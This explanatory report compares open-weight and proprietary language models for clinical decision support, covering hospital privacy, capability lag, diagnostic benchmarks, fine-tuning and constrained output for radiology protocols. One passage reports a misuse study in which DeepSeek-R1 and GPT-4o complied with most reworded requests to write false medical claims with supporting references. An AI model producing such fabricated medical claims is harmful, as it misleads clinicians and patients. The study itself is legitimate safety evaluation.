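# Open-weight language models with structured procedures for clinical decision support, compared with frontier proprietary models

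## Open-weight models, clinical decision support and structured procedures

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its parameters, also called weights, are the billions or trillions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine these predictions. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own computers. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an online service. The strongest models of recent years have mostly come from this second group, and these are usually called proprietary frontier models.

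Both open-weight and frontier proprietary models could be used for clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment. An open-weight model can run inside the hospital's own network, but it starts out less capable. It might be improved by a structured procedure, which is an explicit sequence of steps, format or set of rules that people impose on a model without retraining it. How much of the difference in ability can such a procedure make up, and is the result safe enough for doctors to use?

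### What a hospital gains and gives up

Privacy is the first reason for a hospital to use an open-weight model. ChatGPT and Gemini run in the cloud, so using them sends patient data outside the hospital's network. Hospitals in many countries do not allow this, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience at University Hospital Bonn. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan processes all patient data inside a closed network, which rules out external services. A hospital with this restriction can realistically use only open-weight models.

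The barrier is lower elsewhere. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes cloud processing of clinical notes as dependent on institutional review, contracts and compliance work. Proprietary vendors have made that work easier by including security certification, terms that meet US health-privacy law and zero data retention by default, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes. Where the law permits such contracts, privacy alone does not determine whether to use an open-weight or a proprietary model.

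A second attraction is that a downloaded model doesn't change. The vendor of an online model can change or withdraw it, and an upgrade can perform worse. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested frontier models on cancer treatment decisions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper therefore recommends a fresh evaluation before any update replaces its predecessor in clinical use. However, a downloaded model's medical knowledge stops at its training date, while guidelines continue to change.

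Local models also have no fee per query, which matters most for high-volume work, and a hospital can retrain them on its own material. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a small open-weight model that, after such retraining, matched a leading hosted model at extracting findings from radiology reports, using at most a 24 GB consumer graphics card. Extraction is a narrow task, though, so this result is only weak evidence of clinical judgement.

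Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. A hospital can test such a model's parameters extensively and still not know which texts it was trained on, or whether they included the exam questions in a favourable benchmark.

A hospital that hosts an open-weight model itself gives up some ability and a vendor to run the system. It must buy and run the servers and is responsible for their security. Nowak and colleagues warn that local hosting does not by itself keep data safe, because misconfigured or compromised software can still leak it, and the stored chats and logs also become sensitive records.

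### Decision support is harder than paperwork

Many of the favourable results for language models in medicine concern writing, so it helps to have a classification that clinicians recognise and that separates writing from decisions. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents one, developed with 29 clinicians from 14 specialties. It sorts 121 tasks into five categories: clinical decision support, note generation, patient communication and education, medical research assistance, and hospital administration. When the clinicians assigned the subcategories to categories, their choices matched the intended scheme 96.7% of the time.

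MedHELM defines clinical decision support as analysing patient-specific data and giving clinicians evidence-based recommendations. This covers supporting diagnosis, planning treatment, predicting risks and outcomes, and supplying clinical knowledge such as what a guideline recommends. Note generation means producing the record of a visit or procedure, and patient communication means giving patients health information. A model may well perform differently across these tasks, for example by drafting an excellent discharge letter but giving poor advice on whether to discharge the patient.

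Bedi and colleagues scored nine models from 0 to 1 on 37 benchmarks. The models scored 0.74 to 0.85 on note generation and 0.76 to 0.89 on patient communication, but only 0.63 to 0.77 on decision support. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, had the best score on patient communication (0.89) and tied for the best on note generation (0.85). On decision support it scored 0.70, below OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.77 but within the 0.63 to 0.71 range of the other proprietary models. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025 and newer ones have long overtaken them, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact scores.

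Even the pattern needs careful interpretation, because MedHELM does not score all tasks the same way. It scores questions with fixed answer choices by exact match, while a jury of three language models grades open-ended answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury grades most writing tasks, and it may simply score more leniently than exact matching does.

Some writing tasks also involve clinical decisions. MedHELM classifies imaging reports as note generation, but their conclusions are diagnostic judgements. When radiologists in Bonn tried ten text tasks with a local model, they reported the most critical errors in drafting conclusions from findings.

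### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag in days. The lag is the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a hospital whose rules exclude Chinese models faces roughly twice the lag.

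Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag varies by field, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* calculates six to seven months for cybersecurity. None of these figures is about medicine, and a lag in months cannot be converted directly into a number of diagnostic errors.

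Most hospitals cannot run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The Hokkaido hospital's server has eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) with 1,128 GB of memory in total. It runs the older Kimi K2.6, whose roughly 1 trillion parameters take up 595 GB. At the same ratio, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need around 1,700 GB. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025. By this measure, the Hokkaido system was at least ten months behind the frontier when it went live in September 2026, even though few clinics could match its hardware.

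Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by more when they have to run on smaller hardware. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model of any size trailed the proprietary leader by three points, the best that could run on one server by ten, and the best that could run on a single GPU by twenty-three. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models for one gaming GPU trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, but warned that the real lag might be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

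The smallest models have performed poorly on medical tasks. Bedi and colleagues tested three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. They scored between 0.01 and 0.091 on calculating medical values from a patient's notes, and between 0.192 and 0.406 on a test of clinical knowledge. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but a system that runs on a clinic's own computer would start from a similar level, and a structured procedure would have to improve on it.

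### Kinds of structured procedure

Procedures differ in how much they leave to the model. The least restrictive is a fixed output format, which specifies only the fields the answer must fill and leaves all the reasoning to the model. Even this can change the model's behaviour. For scanned medical forms, the Hokkaido system requires output that distinguishes printed text, handwriting, ticked boxes and blank fields, and forbids the model to replace an unclear number with a plausible one, so gaps in the record stay visible.

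Prompted steps go a little further by specifying the order of the reasoning. The instructions might require the model to list the abnormal findings, then the diagnoses that could explain them, then the evidence against each diagnosis. The model still generates the content of every step, and it may not correct an early mistake in a later step.

A planner is a part of the system dedicated to deciding and tracking the next steps, such as which question to ask or which test to order. In a common variant, several copies of the model play a panel of doctors and discuss the case before the system acts. One might propose diagnoses, another raise objections and a third monitor the cost. These procedures impose a division of labour but rely on the model's own knowledge.

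In an agent, the software around the model, called the harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Ordinary programs can then do the arithmetic and searching instead of the model. Enda and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6 180 questions about their hospital's documents. It answered 10.7% correctly with no documents, 81.3% when the software fetched ten passages by a single search, and 97.2% when the model could search, read and run code for itself. Nearly all of the improvement over the single search came from questions that required filtering or counting. The development team wrote the questions. The experiment also included no proprietary model, so it did not test whether the harness narrows the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. The single fixed search gave the model fewer choices than the tools did and led to fewer correct answers, so a tighter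 procedure is not always better.

The most structured approach runs a guideline's rules as code. A rule executor is a program that applies the guideline's written conditions and always gives the same output for the same input. The model only reads the record and fills in the facts the rules need, such as tumour stage or kidney function. The program then follows the matching guideline pathway, the branch that leads from a patient's findings to a recommended action. This removes the model's medical judgement from the last step, along with its ability to handle patients the guideline's writers did not foresee. A misread laboratory value can still lead to a wrong recommendation, and the program will repeat the error whenever it receives the same value.

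### Measuring how much of the gap a procedure closes

A simple yardstick makes such different experiments comparable:

share of the gap closed = (open model with procedure − open model alone) ÷ (frontier model alone − open model alone)

In an invented test of 100 cases, the open-weight model gets 60 right alone and 75 with the procedure, while the frontier model alone gets 80. The procedure closes 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the share is 0.75. A share of 1 means that the open-weight model with the procedure matches the unaided frontier model, and a negative share means that the open-weight model did worse with the procedure than without it.

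Whether this is a success depends on how the frontier model scores with the same procedure. If it scores 81, the procedure mostly supplied something the stronger model already had, and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 6. If it scores 92, the procedure helps both models, and the gap is still 17 points. The share of the gap closed is 0.75 in both cases, because the formula does not include the frontier model's score with the procedure. An experiment that doesn't measure that score cannot distinguish the two cases.

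The proprietary score of 92 matters a great deal to a hospital that can use either kind of model, but a hospital that is not allowed to use proprietary models only needs to know whether the open-weight score of 75 is good enough for its purpose.

The share is also unstable when the original gap is small. If the open-weight model had started at 76 instead of 60, one more correct case out of 100 would move the share by 25 percentage points. The share is best read alongside the raw scores, and it has no useful meaning if the open-weight model started ahead.

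### What "usable" requires beyond average accuracy

Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistent they are. One might get the same 80 of 100 cases right every time, while another has an 80% chance of being right on each case, so its answer for the same patient may change when asked again (run-to-run variation). A hospital can find out which kinds of case the first system gets wrong and avoid using it for them. This isn't possible with the second system, but a majority vote over five independent runs would raise its accuracy to about 94%. Voting would not improve the first system, whose errors are the same on every run. A single accuracy figure does not show whether a system's errors vary between runs or whether voting would reduce them.

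An error of omission is a failure to recommend an action the patient needs, and an error of commission is a recommendation of something inappropriate or harmful. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, the best proprietary model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.372 for accuracy and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, scored 0.325. But the proprietary model more often recommended treatments that were contraindicated, meaning unsafe for that particular patient. The paper attributes the open-weight models' lower rate of severe failures to more conservative default decisions. Such caution can lead to errors of omission, so a fair comparison has to count both kinds of error.

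Clinicians also need to see what the advice is based on. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) recommends that systems cite their evidence where possible, express uncertainty clearly and have a route for escalating doubtful cases. Procedures can help with citing evidence. The Hokkaido system attaches to each answer the location of the document it used, so a doctor can open it, but someone still has to check the answer against the document.

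Knowing when to refer a case to a human is probably the least tested of these abilities. Bedi and colleagues did not systematically assess whether their models' confidence matched their accuracy, and they left the study of deferral to human experts for future work. A system can avoid errors by referring every case, so the number of referrals should be reported with the accuracy on the remaining cases. For example, a system that refers 30 of 100 cases and gets 68 of the other 70 right makes two errors, while one that answers all 100 and gets 85 right makes 15. Many doctors would prefer the first system, as long as someone has time for the 30 referred cases.

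## Diagnosis from a complete case record

The simplest way to compare models at diagnosis is to give each one the whole written case, including the history, examination and test results, and ask for a diagnosis. The model does not choose which questions to ask or which tests to order, and no planner or rule executor helps it. The difference in scores between open-weight and proprietary models is the initial gap that a structured procedure would have to close. The test is generous to the models because a clinician has already gathered the findings that matter and written them up.

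### Llama 3.1 against GPT-4

*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, a short paper by Buckley, Crowe and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum* (March 2025), reported that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading proprietary model, on diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The cases come from the journal's series on difficult patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Each record opens with a presentation of the case, continues with an expert's discussion of possible diagnoses, and ends with further tests and the final diagnosis (*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, 2025).

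The models wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings. Two physicians scored each list from 0 to 5. A list earned 5 if it contained the actual diagnosis, 4 for something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing came close. The diagnosis's position on the list did not affect the score, so GPT-4 earned a 5 for a patient with neurosyphilis even though it put syphilis tenth out of twelve suggestions.

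Llama's list contained the final diagnosis in 49 of 70 cases (70%) and GPT-4's in 45 (64%). Llama's first suggestion was correct in 29 cases and GPT-4's in 26. The difference between the lists was not statistically significant (P = .35). A range calculated from that P value runs from Llama being about 6 percentage points worse to about 18 points better. Buckley and colleagues warn that the study had little power to detect a difference.

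The scores also come from separate rounds of grading, since physicians had graded GPT-4's lists in an earlier study. The two graders agreed on the score for 66% of GPT-4's lists and 78% of Llama's, so some of the difference between the models could come from the grading.

All 70 cases were published before Llama's training data ended in December 2023, so that data might have included the answers. To check, the researchers added 22 cases from January to July 2024. Llama's list contained the diagnosis in 16 of them (73%), and its first suggestion was correct in 10 (45%), so memorisation probably does not explain its score on the original 70. The researchers did not score GPT-4 on the newer cases, so the comparison between the models covers only those 70.

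In *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases*, a Harvard Medical School news article, Gaige concluded that open-source AI appeared to have caught up with proprietary AI, at least in the case of Llama. The proprietary model was 17 months old when Llama was tested in August 2024, and newer models have since outperformed both.

### Models that fit on local hardware

Few hospitals could run a model with 405 billion parameters, so smaller models matter more in practice. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of smaller models: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. The main task used 207 case reports from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's online library, all from 2025 to exclude cases the models might have seen in training. Each model read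 the patient's history and a description of the scans, then picked a diagnosis from a list that contained the right one. It answered each case three times, and the majority answer counted.

The researchers also set 130 multiple-choice questions on eye disease, 39 about diagnosis and 91 about management. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both tasks.

| Model | Type | Radiology cases | Same cases after fine-tuning | Eye disease: diagnosis | Eye disease: management |
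|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 91.8 | – | 92.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | proprietary | 89.4 | – | 87.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | proprietary | 84.5 | – | 87.2 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | 86.5 | – | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | open-weight | 84.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 70.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 83.1 | – | 84.6 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 81.6 | – | 92.3 | 73.6 |
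| gpt-oss-20b | open-weight | 80.7 | 86.5 | 79.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | open-weight | 76.3 | – | 82.1 | 64.8 |

Without fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B was the best small model on the radiology cases. It made 28 errors, compared with 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got four more cases right than GPT-5-mini, a cheaper proprietary model. There was no clear gap on the eye questions, but each diagnosis question is worth 2.6 points, so the test could miss a small difference.

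Some design choices favour the open-weight models. The table gives the best gpt-oss result from several reasoning settings, while the proprietary OpenAI models ran only at their default. The base versions of the small models also ran on hosted online services. Munim and colleagues estimate that Gemma 4 31B needs about 18 GB of memory, but that assumes heavily compressed parameters, which can reduce accuracy.

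Choosing from a list that contains the right answer is also easier than real diagnosis. The paper counts 87.2% of all errors as clinically plausible alternatives, but it defines these as wrong diagnoses from the list the model had to choose from, so almost any error would qualify. The 14 answers that were off the list or unrelated to the case are more informative, and all of them came from the 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5.

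The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,895 older Eurorad cases. For each case, a larger model from the same family wrote the reasoning in four steps: connect the symptoms to the scan findings, weigh each candidate diagnosis, eliminate the unlikely ones, and settle on an answer. This resembles a structured procedure, except that the model learns it in training instead of receiving it as an instruction. Fine-tuning closed 72% of the gap to GPT-5.1 for Qwen3.5 35B and 67% for gpt-oss-20b, but only 49% and 52% of the gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains for gpt-oss-20b also can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because the fine-tuned version's answers came from a vote over 13 lines of reasoning and the base version's from a vote over three.

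The gain from fine-tuning may not transfer to other hospitals. Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 35B solved 13 cases that its base version had missed, but it missed a few that the base version had solved, for a net gain of about eight. Two of the 13 were solved by no other model, and the training set contained cases closely related to both. Munim and colleagues suggest that the model improved mainly by seeing similar rare diseases, not by reasoning better. If so, a hospital could expect a comparable gain only if its own archive covers the rare diseases it will encounter.

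Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 35B answered correctly in at least one of three runs on 193 of the 207 cases, about 11 more than its majority vote got right. A procedure that could pick out the correct answer would get those additional cases right. It would not help Gemma 4 31B, which gave the same answer to each case in every run.

Every model did worse on managing eye disease than on diagnosing it, and the models showed a similar weakness on treatment in a third task. They graded, on a scale from 1 to 5, diagnoses and treatment plans that older models had written for 125 patients, and Munim and colleagues compared these grades with doctors' grades. On diagnosis, the median difference was zero for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 and all three Qwen models. On treatment, every model graded more generously than the doctors, by a median of 0.08 points for gpt-oss-20b and up to 0.50 for Gemini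 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 and the Qwen models. The models' grades also varied more between runs on treatment than on diagnosis. A hospital that used one of these models to check treatment advice would probably get lenient grades, whether the model was open-weight or proprietary.

### Real admission notes, and what 47 cases can show

Published cases and exam questions are tidier than hospital notes. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, two from DeepSeek and five from OpenAI, on inpatient records from ten Chinese hospitals. The researchers removed the admission diagnosis from each note and asked the models to supply it. Two specialists graded each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, without knowing which model had written it. They compared the answers with the original admission diagnoses,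 which other doctors had checked and, where necessary, corrected.

The researchers excluded three flawed notes, leaving 47 cases. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o with reasoning, which the team used through Microsoft's Copilot, each got 30 fully correct (64%).

This tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally good. With 30 of 47 correct, the 95% confidence interval for each model's true accuracy runs from about 50% to 76%. Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison somewhat more precise than using separate samples would. But if each model solved five cases that the other missed, the interval for the difference would still run from about 13 percentage points in DeepSeek's favour to 13 in GPT-4o's.

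The seven models in the study ranged from 21 correct answers (45%) to 30 (64%), but the test across all seven found no significant difference (P = .14). A sample too small to distinguish 45% from 64% cannot establish that two models are equal. A study would need roughly 155 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference between two models. That figure assumes that exactly one of the two is right on a fifth of the cases, and it rises if they disagree more often.

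In this small sample, the specialists graded 136 answers from the seven models as partly correct. Of these, 67 were incomplete, such as one that named acute heart failure but missed the patient's hypertension. Another 44 were more specific than the evidence allowed, such as one that called a benign ovarian tumour a teratoma. Both models that led on diagnosis extracted facts from the records with 97.7% accuracy, so reading the notes was not the main difficulty.

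The two leading models differed on misuse. The researchers asked for false medical claims with supporting references and reworded the request after a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 complied in 49 of 50 cases and GPT-4o with reasoning in 35. Yang and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models resisted misuse better through Copilot than through ChatGPT, which they attribute to extra filters in Copilot's software. A hospital that runs a downloaded model would have to supply such filters itself.

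The study used DeepSeek's online service rather than a locally hosted system. The researchers translated the Chinese records into English and could not rule out that Copilot had searched the web.

### Where small open-weight models fall behind

The gap is much wider when models must write their own diagnosis and interpret images. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinMM-Bench, a test built from 1,089 published case reports with 3,760 medical images. The model receives the findings in stages, about five per case, without having to ask for them, and has seen everything by the end. Each diagnosis is scored 0, 1 or 2.

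OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, with an average of 1.140, and gave a completely correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 0.718 and was completely correct in 11.2%. Open-weight models often gave partly correct diagnoses. Meta's LLaMA-4-Scout did so in 54.4% of cases but was completely correct in only 8.8%.

The researchers also broke each model's reasoning into individual statements and compared them with the reasoning in the original case report. Fact recall is the share of the report's facts that the model identified. Hallucination is the share of the model's statements that the report did not support, so a true statement that the report left out would also count. GPT-5 had the highest fact recall, at 0.599, while Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.524, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro (0.527). Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, at 0.085, and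 the lowest among open-weight models was LLaMA-4-Scout's 0.132.

Qwen recovered about as many of the relevant facts as Gemini 3 Pro but was worse at turning them into a precise diagnosis. Its average diagnostic score was 0.718, compared with 1.038 for Gemini 3 Pro. The versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering scored lower than the ordinary versions at all three sizes, so procedures that simply ask a model to think for longer may make its diagnoses worse.

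GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet awarded the diagnostic scores and were also among the models tested, so they may have favoured answers that resembled their own. This cannot easily explain the whole gap between proprietary and open-weight models, because Gemini 3 Pro was not a grader and still scored far above every open-weight model. The larger limitation is that ClinMM-Bench did not include the largest open-weight models, and scores rose steadily with size among those it did include.

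*CaseScope* (2026) found a similar gap on pathology images. Open models reached at most 36.4% accuracy in grading tumours, compared with 54.5% to 79.5% for proprietary models. In judging whether statements about an image were true, the median open model was right 62.0% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and the proprietary models were right 83.2% to 93.2% of the time. One open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, missed only 3.3% of malignant or pre-invasive cases, fewer than any proprietary model. But it labelled 89.9% of harmless cases malignant or borderline, so nearly all of those patients would have been sent for unnecessary follow-up.

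A model's size may matter more than whether its weights are public. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested models on diagnosing 1,000 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases through conversation, which is harder than diagnosing from a complete record. Large open-weight models and proprietary models both clearly outperformed small open-weight ones, and the best model scored 32.5 points higher than the worst.

### Naming the disease and listing the alternatives

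Models look strongest at final diagnosis, but that is only part of a doctor's work. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models answered questions on the differential diagnosis, then on tests, the final diagnosis and management, and received more information as each case progressed. Medical students marked an answer as fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones.

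Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports in its summary, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. On the differential diagnosis, often more than 80% of answers were not fully correct. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them.

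The contrast comes partly from the strict marking, which counts a list with one missing disease as a failure. In the paper's analysis of average accuracy, models scored about 21 points higher on final-diagnosis questions than on differential-diagnosis questions, which is still a large gap but a much smaller one. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap of 23.0 points on 20 blood-cancer cases, averaged over 32 models, 15 of them open-weight.

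The marking also explains why Rao's results look different from Llama's 70%. Buckley and colleagues gave full marks to any list that contained the right disease, however many wrong ones it also included. Most such lists would fail under Rao's rule. A long list with some poor suggestions can still remind a doctor of an overlooked disease, but it can lead to unnecessary tests if the doctor uses it to plan testing.

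Rao and colleagues found no significant differences between developers, so their study does not show that open-weight models were behind. The only open-weight models they tested were DeepSeek V3 and R1. All the models were weak at differential diagnosis. The researchers switched off web search and optional reasoning settings and added no tools, so they tested the models without the help that a structured procedure might give.

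### Medical fine-tuning as an alternative to procedures

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a hospital could use it instead of a procedure or together with one. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters, on about 534,000 medical questions and answers. The average score of the largest, Apertus-70B, on five medical benchmarks rose from 48.35% to 54.56%. MedGemma-27B, Google's open-weight medical model, scored 63.75%, so fine-tuning closed 40% of the gap between them. None of these models performed close to the level of frontier proprietary models.

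On the multiple-choice benchmarks, three of the six models improved by 3 to 5 points. The other three barely changed, including Gemma-3-27B, which was already fairly strong. Google's own medical training also produced uneven gains on ClinMM-Bench. MedGemma scored 0.050 points higher than the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size at 4 billion parameters, but only 0.015 higher at 27 billion. Its hallucination rate was lower at both sizes.

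On HealthBench, which grades free-text answers against criteria written by physicians, Apertus-70B improved from 39.4% to 49.3%. Part of the gain came from longer answers. After a correction for length, the scores were 35.7% and 40.3%, a gain of 4.6 points instead of 9.9.

After fine-tuning, four of the six models also lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. Fixed output formats and multi-step prompts depend on this ability, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model may make it harder to control with a structured procedure. Fine-tuning and structured procedures therefore need to be tested together. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues state that their models are not intended for clinical use.

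### In what sense open-weight models have caught up

The evidence supports only a limited claim, that good open-weight models diagnose complete written cases about as well as proprietary models that are older or cheaper than the best of their time. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release, and Gemma 4 31B scored slightly above GPT-5-mini on radiology cases. DeepSeek-R1 also tied with GPT-4o, but that comparison adds little evidence because it used 47 cases.

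The evidence does not show that a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer matches the best proprietary models. The best small model was about five points behind when choosing the diagnosis from a list. On ClinMM-Bench, where models had to read the images and write the diagnosis, GPT-5 was completely correct three times as often as the best open-weight model tested. The largest open-weight models, which ClinMM-Bench left out, may well do better.

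Even if open-weight models matched proprietary ones, they would not be accurate enough for clinical use. On real admission notes, the two leading models gave a fully correct diagnosis in fewer than two-thirds of cases.

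## Choosing a radiology protocol with a fixed output format

When a doctor requests a scan, a radiologist chooses a protocol, which specifies the type of scanner (the modality), the part of the body, the use of a contrast agent (a dye that makes vessels and organs stand out) and how soon the patient needs the scan. Request forms are short and full of abbreviations, so choosing takes an experienced person some time. The protocol must also be entered in a scheduling system that accepts only certain values, so the task is a natural test of a fixed output format, the lightest structured procedure.

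### The Bonn experiment

*Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 request forms, half for CT and half for MRI. A radiologist wrote the forms to imitate real ones from University Hospital Bonn, including their typing errors and ambiguities. Two of the models were proprietary, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other three, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's medgemma-27b, were open-weight and ran on a local server. All five date from 2025 and have stronger successors.

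Each model processed every form twice. It first answered in free text, then had to fill in a record in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. The record allowed CT or MRI, one or more of 31 body regions, one or more of five contrast phases (the timing of the images relative to the contrast injection, including no injection) and one of three urgency levels.

Two experienced radiologists agreed on the correct answers. A program checked the JSON records first, and the radiologists then decided whether each mismatch was acceptable. A wrong urgency level always counted as an error. The radiologists judged the free-text answers entirely by hand.

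### How software enforces a format

A model can ignore an instruction to use a format, so for the open-weight models the researchers added constrained decoding, in which software blocks invalid text as the model writes. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software, which Dong, Ruan and colleagues describe in *XGrammar* (2024), gives zero probability to any token that would break the format's rules if added to the text so far, then rescales the other probabilities to add up to 100%.

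Suppose a model reaches the modality field and assigns probabilities of 50% to MRI, 30% to CT and 20% to ultrasound. The format doesn't allow ultrasound, so MRI rises to 62.5% and CT to 37.5%. The odds between MRI and CT are still five to three, so if CT is the right choice, the model will probably get it wrong.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, turn this into a general result:

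probability of the correct answer with the constraint = its probability without the constraint ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

Each Z is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens at one step in generating the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the format permits the correct answer. The gain comes entirely from probability that the model would otherwise have given to invalid answers. If the model gives "routine" the highest probability for a patient who needs a scan today, the software won't block it, because all three urgency levels are valid.

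### Results for each part

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Product" is the four accuracies multiplied together, and "all correct" is the measured share of forms with all four parts right.

| Model | Answer | Modality | Region | Contrast | Urgency | Product | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | free | 100 | 100 | 95.0 | 80 | 76.0 | 76 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | format | 95 | 85 | 78.0 | 82 | 51.6 | 53 |
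| Gemini 2.5 Pro | free | 94 | 98 | 87.0 | 72 | 57.7 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | format | 98 | 99 | 95.0 | 69 | 63.6 | 66 |
| Qwen3-235B | free | 93 | 94 | 87.9 | 54 | 41.5 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | format | 95 | 90 | 85.0 | 57 | 41.4 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | free | 95 | 97 | 85.9 | 51 | 40.4 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | format | 97 | 93 | 72.0 | 61 | 39.6 | 41 |
| medgemma-27b | free | 87 | 88 | 73.0 | 67 | 37.4 | 31 |
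| medgemma-27b | format | 77 | 88 | 64.0 | 73 | 31.7 | 34 |

The best open-weight models were close to the proprietary ones on modality and region. On contrast phase, the best proprietary score was 95.0% (GPT-5-Thinking) and the best open-weight score was 87.9% (Qwen), with overlapping confidence intervals. Urgency was the hardest part for most models. Bahaaeldin and colleagues attribute this to short forms containing few clues and to models treating harmless details, such as planning for an operation, as warning signs.

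A third-year resident got 80 forms completely right, about the same as GPT-5-Thinking answering in free text. A first-year resident got 19 right alone and 65 with GPT-5-Thinking's help, but the second attempt came later, so some of the gain may come from experience. The researchers did not repeat the assisted test with an open-weight model, which a hospital with a closed network would need.

### From small differences to a large one

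A protocol is correct only if all four of its parts are correct. If errors in the parts were independent, the chance of a fully correct protocol would be the product of the four accuracies. For GPT-5-Thinking in free text, the product is 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, which equals the measured figure. For Qwen, it is 0.93 × 0.94 × 0.879 × 0.54 = 0.415, and the measured figure is 41%.

Multiplying the scores for the first three parts gives 95% for GPT-5-Thinking and 77% for Qwen, so three gaps of 6 or 7 points become a gap of 18. The gap on urgency is larger, at 80% against 54%. Qwen's product for all four parts would have been about 61% if it had matched GPT-5-Thinking only on urgency, compared with 51% if it had matched it only on the other three parts. A hospital that wanted to improve this system should therefore start with urgency.

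The products don't match the measured figures exactly, because errors are not independent. If two parts are each 90% accurate, 90% of forms are fully correct when the errors always fall on the same forms, 80% when they never do, and 81% when they are independent. A measured figure above the product suggests that errors cluster on difficult forms, and a figure below it suggests that they are spread across different forms.

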